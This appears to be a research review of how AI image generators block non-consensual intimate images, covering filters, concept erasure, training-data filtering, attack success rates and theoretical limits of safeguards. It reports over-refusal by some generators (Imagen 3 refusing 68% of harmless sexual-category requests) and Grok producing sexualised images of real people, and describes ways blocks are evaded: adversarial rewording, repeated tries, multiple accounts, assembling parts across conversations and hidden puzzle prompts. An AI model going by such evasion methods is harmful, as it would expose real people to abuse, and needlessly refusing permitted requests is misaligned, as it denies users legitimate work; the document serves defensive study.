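# Durable blocks against non-consensual intimate images in AI image generators: methods and evidence

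## How image generators block intimate images, and what a permanent block would mean

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude, sexualised or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. AI-generated NCII is NCII that AI systems make or alter, from a written description or an ordinary photograph. Newspapers often call it "deepfake pornography". Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that activists object to this phrase because "pornography" wrongly suggests consent. The paper counts eleven kinds of technology that support this abuse, including search engines and payment processors. A block in an image generator acts on only three of them: the datasets, the models, and the apps or websites through which people use the models.

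The matter became urgent in 2026 because a mass-market product had begun to make such images in public. After xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok in December 2025, sexualised pictures of real people spread on the social network X. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the company then restricted the feature and that authorities in California and Britain opened investigations. The restrictions did not end the practice. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) still found such images in about 3% of the February and March conversations in which Grok produced a picture.

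### From a request to a picture

When a user asks for a picture of a lighthouse at dusk, most generators whose workings are public produce it with a diffusion model, a program that starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that Stable Diffusion and many later systems follow.

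A text encoder first turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. The program then fills a grid with random numbers. This grid is much smaller than the finished picture, because the model works on a compressed form of images (a "latent") and a separate decoder adds the fine detail later. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba that compresses images 16 to 1 in each direction, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with 64 numbers in each cell.

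The main network receives the noisy grid, the current step and the encoded request, and predicts the noise in the grid. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the words influence this prediction through cross-attention, a calculation in which each cell of the grid draws most on the words that best match its current contents. In one common procedure, the generator then subtracts the predicted noise to get a rough estimate of the clean picture, mixes the noise back in at a slightly lower level, and runs the network again. Qwen-Image-2.0 repeats this loop 40 times in its full version and 4 times in a faster version that its developers trained to imitate the full one. At the end, the decoder turns the grid into pixels.

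Developers train an image generator by adding a known amount of noise to a picture and having the network predict that noise. They then adjust the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to reduce the squared error between the predicted and actual noise. The network thus learns to recover from noise what its training pictures showed, though it can also combine things that never appeared together in one picture.

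Many newer models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise towards a picture instead of predicting the noise itself. The difference matters little here. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats diffusion and flow-matching models as one process that repeatedly applies a learned update, and its method for removing unsafe content works on that update in both. It is less clear whether the big commercial systems work this way. OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 uses diffusion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

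### Guidance

Developers usually strengthen the pull of the request with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At every step the network makes two predictions, a conditional one with the request and an unconditional one with a blank in its place. The sampler combines them:

final prediction = unconditional prediction + g × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

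The difference in the brackets is the contribution of the request, and g sets how much to exaggerate it. With g = 0 the request has no effect, and with g = 1 the formula returns the conditional prediction. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one number in the grid without the request and 0.30 with it. At g = 7.5 the final prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. (Ho and Salimans write the rule as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, which is equivalent when g = 1 + w.) One network can make both predictions because its developers blank out the description in some randomly chosen training examples.

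The formula can also be used to block content. With a minus sign in front of g, it moves the picture away from whatever the request describes. A developer can apply this push while the picture forms, leaving the weights unchanged, or use the reversed prediction as a training target, so that the model learns to avoid the unwanted content. Several methods of concept erasure, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, start from the second approach.

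### When the user adds a photograph

An image-editing model takes a picture and an instruction and returns a changed picture. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) introduced an early one, built from Stable Diffusion with few changes. An encoder, the counterpart of the decoder, compresses the uploaded photograph into a grid. At every step, the network receives this clean grid alongside the noisy one through a few extra input channels. The model was trained on about 454,000 synthetic examples, each with an instruction and a picture before and after the change, and it also worked on real photographs.

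Guidance now has two dials, one for the photograph and one for the instruction:

final prediction = prediction with neither + s₁ × (prediction with photograph − prediction with neither) + s₂ × (prediction with both − prediction with photograph)

A higher s₁ keeps the result closer to the photograph, and a higher s₂ makes it follow the instruction more strictly.

Current systems tend to use one model for both generating and editing images. In Qwen-Image-2.0, a vision-language model, which processes pictures as well as text, replaces the older text encoder, and the compressed photograph and encoded words are combined in one sequence. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes a model that switches from generating to editing whenever it is given a reference picture. Its image encoder runs only when there is a reference picture, while its decoder always runs.

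From text alone, a model can usually depict a particular person only if it learned that person's face in training, which in practice mostly means famous people. When a model edits a photograph, the photograph supplies the likeness, so anyone with a picture online is a possible target for NCII, and the instruction need not name them. Developers also train models to preserve identity, which makes these edits more convincing. The Qwen Team, for example, rewarded its model for preserving a person's identity in the parts of the picture that the instruction does not touch. Developers are unlikely to give this up, because honest users want it in a photo editor.

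### Five places for a block

Developers can start blocking intimate images by filtering the training data, since a model trained without such pictures should be bad at making them. The Qwen Team, for example, ran eight filters on its first batch of data, including one for sexual and other unsuitable pictures. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested this approach by training models on data with varying amounts of unsafe content and generating 10,000 images with each. More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but some unsafe output remained even with the strictest filtering.

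A developer can also use concept erasure, which changes a trained model's weights with the aim of removing a concept. Most methods use fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples. Others calculate the weight changes directly, and at least one changes the text encoder but not the image network.

The other three places are in the software around the model: a check of the request, a check of the uploaded image and a check of the output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes all three. A language model screens the request before it reaches the generator. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded pictures together, and later inspects the finished image before the user sees it. The combined check is important for edits, because an innocent photograph and a bland instruction can together make a harmful request. OpenAI also filters its training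 data, so its card covers four of the five places, all except concept erasure.

The value of these outer checks depends on who runs the software. Users reach a hosted model only through its owner's service, so every request has to pass the checks. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without them. Stable Diffusion, for example, shipped with an output checker that a user running the model at home can leave out. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 5,940 pairs of picture and instruction, some harmful and some harmless, to a hosted Alibaba editing service and to the open-weight model on which it is based. The service blocked only 6.8% of the pairs, and the copy on the researchers' own machine blocked none.

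### Four meanings of "permanent"

Developers and researchers use "durable" and "permanent" to make at least four different claims about a block. Each claim assumes that an attacker has a certain level of access.

| What the block has to survive | What an attacker must be able to reach | Places where a block can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording of the request | Requests only | All five |
| Changes to the input image | Requests and images | All five, though the check of the request has less to work with |
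| Further training | The weights | Training data and weights |
| Being switched off by whoever runs the model | The weights, or control of the service | Training data and weights |

Rewording includes adversarial prompts, which are requests written or computed to get blocked content past a safeguard. Anyone with an account can try one, and most published studies test safeguards this way.

A block that passes a harder one of these four tests may still fail an easier one. A company's filters may work well against reworded prompts, but its management can relax them at any time. An erased model has no filter to delete, so the person running it cannot just switch the block off, but an oddly phrased prompt may bring the content back. Further training is a separate test because it takes data, computing time and some skill, whereas leaving out a filter takes almost no effort.

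Zheng and colleagues show how much depends on the definition. They set out to build a durable defence for open-weight models, meaning one that stays in force after release. They assume an attacker who runs the model privately, removes every external filter and rephrases requests at will, but works only with text. They explicitly exclude retraining, because an attacker who can retrain a model can in principle restore whatever its developers erased. They therefore use "durable" to cover the first and last rows of the table, and leave the middle two untested. That scope is reasonable for a research paper, but it would be a poor basis for telling the public that a model can no longer make such images.

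### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of a block's strength is the attack success rate, the share of bypass attempts that yield the blocked content. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain why this rate is not the simple percentage it appears to be. Their examples come from chatbots, but the same arithmetic applies to image generators.

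A block that rarely fails on a single try can still be unreliable, because someone who wants a particular picture can repeat the request. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% against the same model. The first attack had 392 tries at each forbidden request and kept the most promising answer, while the second had a single try. Repetition alone can produce a gap of that size. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

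The other difficulty is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If the true rate is a, the measured rate comes out on average at

(share of real successes that the judge catches) × a + (share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right in 80% of cases on each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Judging NCII is harder still, because a nudity detector responds to bare skin and cannot tell whether the person is real or agreed to the picture. It may also well miss a sexualised image of someone who is clothed. Reports of an attack success rate therefore need to state the model, the attack and the judge, and preferably the number of tries.

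Even a well-measured attack success rate is easy to game, since a generator that refuses everything has a rate of zero. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured both on image generators from 2023 and 2024, using harmless requests that sound risky and harmful counterparts to them. In the category of sexual content, Google's Imagen 3 refused every harmful request but also 68% of the harmless ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused 7.5% of the harmless requests but only 16.5% of the harmful ones.

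Across systems and categories, safety and over-refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean an identical ordering), but the trade-off varied between systems. When Cheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through its programming interface, it refused 98.5% of the harmful sexual requests and 34% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocked almost as many harmful requests as Imagen 3 but refused half as many harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues deliberately used only plainly worded harmful requests and left out adversarial prompts, so Imagen 3's perfect score does not show whether its block survives rewording.

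Reports also commonly omit how many harmless requests a filter blocks. OpenAI reports that for 0.52% of its test prompts on sexual content, an unsafe picture from the main Images 2.5 model reached the user. Every prompt in that test aimed at a forbidden image, so the figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests the same filters stop. The share of harmless requests blocked also depends heavily on which ones the testers choose. Yang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini blocked 14.0% of benign edits in their main test, where many of the pictures touched on risky themes, and 3.6% on a separate set of everyday photographs.

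## Theory: what a block can and cannot guarantee

Even a filter that recognised everything in a picture without error would produce some over-refusal, because whether an intimate image is lawful or abusive often depends on a fact about the people involved that the picture does not contain.

### Consent is not in the pixels

In England and Wales, whether creating an intimate image is a crime can depend on facts that the file does not show. A provision titled *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult* amended the Sexual Offences Act 2003 to make it an offence to intentionally create such an image of a person who does not consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that the person does. Under the definitions in *Part 1 Sexual Offences* of the Act, courts judge that belief on all the circumstances, including any steps the creator took to find out. A woman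 who edits a photograph of herself can therefore produce the same file as a stranger who makes the same edit without her consent or a reasonable belief in it, but only the stranger commits the offence.

A filter works from the request, the uploaded picture and the output, so it must treat two users alike if all three are the same. Suppose a service receives 1,000 indistinguishable requests, and the person depicted has agreed in 50 of them. Allowing them all lets through 950 abusive images, while refusing them all blocks 50 legitimate requests. Better training cannot reduce both numbers, because nothing in the filter's input separates the two groups.

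Social media companies face the same problem with images that users post. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (June 2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, considered an eight-second Instagram clip of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend of hers reported it as an AI-made impersonation. The woman had closed her account and did not report it herself, so Meta concluded that it had no sign she was a real person and left the clip up for adults. The Board ordered its removal and found that sexualised AI impersonation is "non-consensual by default".

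Meta objected in its reply, also titled *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), that this presumption would remove pictures that people share willingly too. The Board had already accepted that this would happen occasionally, and thought the harm to victims was serious enough to justify it. The case for a presumption is stronger for an image generator. A platform can wait for a report from the person depicted, but that person usually doesn't know when someone is generating the picture.

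A service could instead ask for proof of consent. The Board considered letting users opt in to face matching, which would flag possible misuse of their likeness, but rejected it because of the risks to privacy and of surveillance and bias. Meta has also not found a reliable way to verify, at scale, that a person who reports an image on another's behalf has the authority to do so.

The remaining option for developers is to refuse a wider class of pictures than NCII. The simplest choice is all realistic nudity, which a program can learn to recognise. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) gives nudity as an example of a harm that needs no outside context, unlike images whose meaning depends on current events. Such a block would also stop nude art, medical illustration and nude images of invented characters. It would still miss the Instagram clip, which showed no nudity.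 Experts told the Board that in some conservative communities even a fake picture of a fully clothed woman with men can lead to ostracism or violence.

A developer could instead refuse all sexualised edits of real people. This rule fits the harm more closely and leaves invented characters alone. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, asked for a similar boundary in European law, with a precise definition of consent and a general exemption for pictures of people who do not exist. But Meta's mistake about the Instagram clip shows that whether a person is real may not be visible in the image either. When a user uploads a photograph, the developer can reasonably presume that the person in it exists, although this means refusing some edits to AI-made portraits.

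A developer also has to decide how broadly to define "sexualised" before anyone can measure whether a filter works. Meta deliberately defines "near nude" more broadly in its policy on non-consensual images than in its general nudity policy, so the clip counted as near nude under the first but not the second.

### Filters and the models they guard

Several theoretical papers argue that no filter can reliably catch the class of content a developer has chosen to block. These papers concern language models, so how far their results apply to image generators depends on their assumptions.

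In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) first argue that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is harmful, because Rice's theorem rules out any general way to decide what a program will do. This argument has little bearing on images, since a finished picture does nothing further when someone opens it.

Glukhov and colleagues also consider disguised outputs. Suppose a model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, such as a cipher. Any harmless-looking output might then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, and only the user would know. They prove that a filter that must also catch the encoded versions has to allow either everything or nothing. The assumption fits a language model that can run code, but it fits an ordinary diffusion model poorly, because developers train such models to draw recognisable pictures, not to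 scramble them by an arbitrary rule. A chat system that combines an image generator with other software comes closer to meeting the assumption, but its developer can check each generated picture before any other tool can alter it.

The argument from assembled parts applies better to image generators. A user requests several permitted parts in separate conversations and combines them afterwards, so a filter that checks each output separately never checks the forbidden whole. The model needs no unusual ability for this. How much the argument matters for images depends on what the developer blocks. A service that blocks only a combination may allow each part on its own, whereas blocking an entire part, such as realistic nudity, prevents the user from getting it.

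Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user may gain very little by assembling forbidden output from permitted parts. Someone who builds a forbidden text out of permitted letters, for example, must already know the text. Likewise, the smaller the permitted parts of a picture, the more of the work the user does without the generator.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from a different weakness. Companies want filters that are cheaper to run than the model behind them, and a cheaper program may miss things that the model understands. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that a sender can seal quickly but that nobody else can open without a set amount of computing. In the version they use, opening the puzzle means calculating

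r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a reader without the primes has to square r again and again, t times in a row, and extra computers do not speed this up. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

Ball and colleagues then construct a language model that recovers such a puzzle from the seemingly random word choices in an innocent-looking prompt, solves it and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

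The theorem proves that such models can exist, but it does not show that any actual product is one. Although Ball and colleagues concede that the behaviour is contrived, they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have turned into real ones before. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. The construction still seems remote from current image generators, because running a denoising network 4 or 40 times gives it no obvious way to solve a cryptographic puzzle. It seems less remote from systems that let a language model reason before drawing.

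The gap in ability does matter for image generators too, because a filter has to interpret a request at least as well as the generator does. This is easier to achieve for image services than for chatbots, since a large language model that screens requests may well interpret them better than the generator's text encoder. That advantage shrinks as generators such as Qwen-Image-2.0 adopt vision-language models to interpret prompts.

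Ball and colleagues prove that some harmful outputs escape every efficient output filter, including filters that use more computing than the model. But in their construction, the harm lies in a hidden message that takes extremely long to unlock, and they note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. Realistic nudity is usually visible in the finished picture, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good nudity filter. However, no filter can determine consent from the picture alone, regardless of computing power, because the picture doesn't show whether the person consented.

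Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Concept erasure operates on those internals, but Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) that robust erasure must damage any concepts that overlap with the erased one. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a more hopeful theorem, that an erased concept cannot return in combined prompts, but it assumes that concepts do not overlap.

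The broadest claim, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is that some adversarial prompt will get past any finite set of rules guarding an AI system. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) reaches this conclusion by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. When NIST announced the proof in June 2026, it named deepfakes among the content that an AI system's rules are supposed to stop.

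The mathematics supports a weaker claim than this. In the proof, the checker fails to verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, but nothing connects that statement to whether the prompt is harmful. The conclusion also cannot hold for every filter, since a filter that refuses all requests lets no harmful one through. It is still reasonable to say of useful filters that people can phrase a request in more ways than any list of rules anticipates. Vassilev's examples of ambiguous language support that point without relying on Gödel.

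*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proposes a way around the results on filters, which is to combine the probabilities that several models assign to an output without inspecting the output itself. This can help only if some of the models are safe. It would also be hard to use with diffusion models, because these probabilities take a lot of computation to calculate.

### What randomised smoothing can prove

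Guarantees do exist for a narrower problem. An attacker can often change a classifier's output by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to rule this out for changes below a certain size.

Take a filter that answers "block" or "allow" for an uploaded picture. Instead of running it once, the developer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise of strength σ to every value in each copy, and adopts the majority answer. If a share p of the noisy copies gets that answer, no change smaller than

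R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations. To get the size of a change, one squares the change in each value, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and altering the picture moves the whole cloud. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most copies get the same answer as before. In the worst case, a change of a given size lowers the majority's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − size/σ), which reaches one half exactly when the size equals R.

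With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and pixel values from 0 to 1, R is about 0.58. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values. If the attacker changes all of them by the same amount, the size of the change is that amount times √786,432, or about 887. The guarantee therefore covers changes of up to 0.58 / 887 ≈ 0.00066 per value, about a sixth of one grey level (1/255 ≈ 0.0039). Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so in them the guarantee covers one-level changes to at most about 22,000 of the 786,432 values.

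Everyday edits far exceed this radius. Brightening a whole picture by one grey level, which nobody would notice, is a change of six times the radius. Recolouring a tenth of the picture by 50 levels is about 95 times the radius. Cropping a photograph and stretching it back to its original size shifts nearly everything in it. If the typical value changes by 20 levels as a result, the change is about 120 times the radius.

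Larger radii are possible, but they reduce accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The second column below shows each radius as a change spread evenly across a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Radius | Change per value, in grey levels | Correct, with a guarantee at this radius | Correct on unaltered pictures |
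|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 44% |

A filter with two answers has an easier task than a classifier with 1,000 categories, so it would probably score better. Larger pictures tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which allows a larger radius, but the benefit is limited because the radius is spread over more values. If the tolerable noise doubles when the width and height double, the permitted change per value stays the same.

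Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula cannot be improved, because for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would switch its answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that other kinds of noise give guarantees of other shapes, and also covers several negative results about the method. Despite these limits, a real filter may still recognise a cropped photograph well, but the developer has to test whether it does.

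The guarantee is also only that the filter gives the same result for near-identical pictures, not that the result is correct. If the filter wrongly allows a picture, smoothing makes it wrongly allow all the near-identical ones too. Calculating a radius also takes many runs. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds, while a majority vote over 100 copies, without a radius, took 0.15 seconds.

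### Repeated attempts

Repetition can defeat a block that rarely fails, as the example of 392 tries showed. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 3% chance of getting past the block, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. To keep that chance down to 5%, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per try to about 0.1%.

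Real tries are not independent. The generator starts from fresh noise each time, but a check on the request usually gives the same result for the same words. Suppose the 3% is an average over requests of which a tenth succeed 30% of the time and the rest never do. Someone who picks one of these requests at random and repeats it 50 times then has about a 10% chance of success, rather than the 78% the formula gives. The formula's estimate can also be too low, because people change a request after a refusal and tell each other what worked, so later tries may succeed more often than the first.

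The expected number of images is simpler to calculate because the tries don't have to be independent. A million tries with an average success rate of 3% yield 30,000 images on average, even if the successes cluster. This number is more useful to a company that wants to know how much abuse its service produces, while the chance of at least one success matters more to a person being targeted.

Account limits reduce the number of tries. If a service suspends an account after five blocked requests, a user with a 3% chance per try has about a 14% chance of getting a picture before the suspension. But with ten accounts, the same user gets 50 tries and a 78% chance. On average, one success would take about seven accounts, so the value of the limit depends on how much money, time or identity checking a new account requires.

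Honest users also run into such limits. If a service blocks 3.6% of everyday edits, as Gemini did in the tests by Yang and colleagues, someone who edits only innocent pictures would reach five blocks after about 140 edits. A service that suspends accounts would do better to count only the blocks it is confident about and to let old ones expire. This calculation does not apply to open-weight models, because nobody counts or limits the tries.

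### Raising the cost of abuse

Security engineers usually work without proof that a system is safe. Glukhov and colleagues conclude from their theorems that AI developers should do the same, adding ordinary security measures such as access controls and user monitoring instead of expecting a better classifier to solve filtering. Monitoring also helps with assembled outputs, because a service that reviews an account's history may notice what separate checks miss.

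Vassilev similarly argues that defenders who search for weaknesses and close them still make progress, because the Gödel argument gives attackers no recipe for finding the prompt that works. NIST's announcement lists three parts of this defense: teams that look for new adversarial prompts before attackers do, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage when a block fails. The aim is to make a new bypass require more resources than attackers have.

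This reasoning fits intimate images fairly well. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate has far fewer resources than the state-backed hackers NIST has in mind, so modest obstacles may be enough. The history of the abuse also suggests that the effort required matters. The Oversight Board cites a 2023 report by the analysis company Graphika, which found that AI-made NCII had moved from custom work on niche forums to an automated business at scale. If the abuse spread partly because the images became easier to make, obstacles to making them should reduce it.

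Users blocked by one service can turn to whichever tool is easiest to use. If an open-weight model or a careless competitor makes the same picture for free, a strong block on one service stops people who would not bother to look elsewhere, but otherwise mostly protects that service's reputation. Preparing for failure also helps less here than in most of computer security, because a company can restore a database after an attack but cannot recall a picture that a victim's classmates have already saved.

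European lawmakers have not asked for proof either. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), their new ban requires "reasonable and adequate" safety measures that reliably prevent such images, and companies are expected to correct misuse once they observe it or someone reports it.

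## Experiments on filtering the training data

Filtering the training data is the earliest of the five blocks, and any protection it gives remains after the weights are released. The idea is that a model trained without nude images has no examples to learn from about what an unclothed body looks like.

### Score, threshold, discard, train

Filtering usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be sexual. The developer chooses a threshold, discards every picture that scores above it and trains the model on the rest.

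Scoring takes computing time. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) timed one detector at 0.17 seconds per picture. At that rate, a single processor would need more than ten years to score two billion pictures. Companies can spread the work over many processors or use existing scores, such as those the non-profit LAION supplies with LAION-5B, its collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures from the web.

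A lower threshold removes more nudity but also more harmless pictures. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used a threshold of 0.2 on LAION's score, which kept over 90% of one LAION subset. The choice of classifier can matter as much. *No Safe Dose* ran four classifiers on the same 7.94 million pictures to detect unsafe content of any kind, and one flagged 1.2% while another flagged 12.8%.

A developer who discovers a gap in the filter after training has to repeat the training, which is the expensive step. The *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists 200,000 processor-hours for training the first version of Stable Diffusion. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B after developers had trained models on it. Cleaned versions of the collection followed, but Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is still widely used, was trained on the earlier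 data, according to *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026).

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known early attempt was Stable Diffusion 2.0, which the British company Stability AI released in late 2022. To filter sexual content out of the training data, the company discarded every picture with a LAION score above 0.1. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim was to prevent child abuse images. He argued that an open model could not contain both children and sexual content ("NSFW", or "not safe for work"). "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Some users accused the company of censorship.

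The filter also removed many harmless pictures. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI said it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the data, which made good pictures of people harder to get. Within weeks, the company trained the model further with a threshold of 0.98, which discards only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe. It released the result as version 2.1 and reported better anatomy and hands. The looser filter may explain only part of the improvement, because version 2.1 also had more training.

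Despite these filters, models of the 2.x series produced sexually explicit pictures in later tests cited by Creţu and colleagues. This is less surprising for version 2.1, given its threshold, than for version 2.0.

Since then, developers that filter their training data, such as the Qwen Team and OpenAI, have disclosed few details. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also pledged to follow recommendations from child-safety groups, which include keeping children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. But *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that developers usually don't publish details of their training data, so outsiders can rarely check what the data contains.

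*No Safe Dose* provides some indirect evidence on filtering. It sent the same requests to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year, while nudity stayed flat. This is consistent with developers filtering out nudity and neglecting other unsafe content, although other safeguards could produce the same pattern.

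### A controlled test

The main experiment in *No Safe Dose* varied only the training pictures, so it shows the effect of filtering more clearly. Nine-tenths of the requests asked for unsafe content such as violence or nudity, and a classifier called LlavaGuard judged the generated pictures. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, so were 26.4% of the generated ones. At 1.2%, the natural level in this collection, 20.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe, and with no flagged pictures in the training data, 16.6% still were.

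The output of nudity and sexual content depended more on the training data than the output of any other category. This is encouraging for blocking intimate images, and it makes sense because a model needs examples to draw a naked body, while cruelty or humiliation often depends on how a viewer interprets a scene. Yet nudity was also the largest category among the remaining failures. In a sample of 4,000 requests to a model trained without flagged pictures, 609 produced an unsafe image, and 154 of those 609 were requests for nudity.

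Pictures that the filter missed explain only a little of the remaining unsafe output. When the researchers discarded everything that any of four classifiers flagged, the unsafe share fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Keeping the original filter but replacing the text encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings reduced the share more, to 9.6%. The researchers trained these models on AI-generated pictures; training on real photographs gave a higher unsafe share, 23.1%. They attribute much of the remaining unsafe output to the model's ability to combine harmless parts into an unsafe picture.

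### Recombination

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles in two colours and two sizes. They left some of the eight combinations out of the training data, but the models learned to draw those too. The skill appeared rather suddenly, because a picture is correct only if its shape, colour and size are all right. If a model gets each of these right half the time, about 0.5³ = 12.5% of its pictures are correct. At 95% each, the figure is about 86%. A gap in the training data may therefore be a better safeguard in a weak model than in a strong one.

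Models sometimes fail to recombine what they have learned. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew lizards in novel colours but struggled to recolour a panda, probably because its training pictures showed pandas in only one colouring. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety a model needs. Their models got about 40% of unseen shape-colour pairings right when each shape had appeared with two colours on average in training, and all of them right with six or more.

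The same models did much worse beyond the range of their training data. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they drew slightly larger ones but failed at 27 pixels and above. Both studies used simple shapes, so it is uncertain how far the numbers apply to photographs. But the results suggest that a filter works best when the model can't produce the missing content just by combining familiar things.

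Non-consensual intimate images combine a person's likeness with a naked or sexualised body. Removing only images that combine the two from the training data leaves both parts in place. Removing likenesses is hardly practical. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* that Stable Diffusion models could imitate a face or an art style after 200 to 600 training pictures. In an image-editing model, the uploaded photograph supplies the likeness anyway. A developer who wants to prevent these images through the training data therefore has to remove all nudity from it.

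### Removing children from the data

Child sexual abuse material combines a person under 18 with sexually explicit conduct. Creţu and colleagues tested what happens when a developer tries to remove one of these two parts entirely from the training data. They chose to remove children because "child" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct".

The researchers could not legally or ethically generate the abuse images, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They used a filter to remove images of children from the training data, kept images of glasses, and tested whether the model could still generate a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses partly because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers perceive that person as a child.

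The researchers worked with two public datasets. CC3M provided 2.3 million pictures with carefully cleaned captions, and LAION-Face provided 34.3 million web pictures of people with much rougher captions. They first compared more than 20 detectors on hand-labelled samples. The best one, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9% of the children in the CC3M sample but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. They estimated that the filter discarded 27% of CC3M and that about three-quarters of the discarded pictures contained no child.

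On LAION-Face, the same detector found only 87.3% of the children. Another combination reached 92.4% on the sample, but labelling the whole dataset with it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost $23,400.

The researchers then trained a Stable Diffusion-type model on each dataset, once with the filter and once without. Paid raters recorded, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses. They also estimated the person's age. An attempt counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

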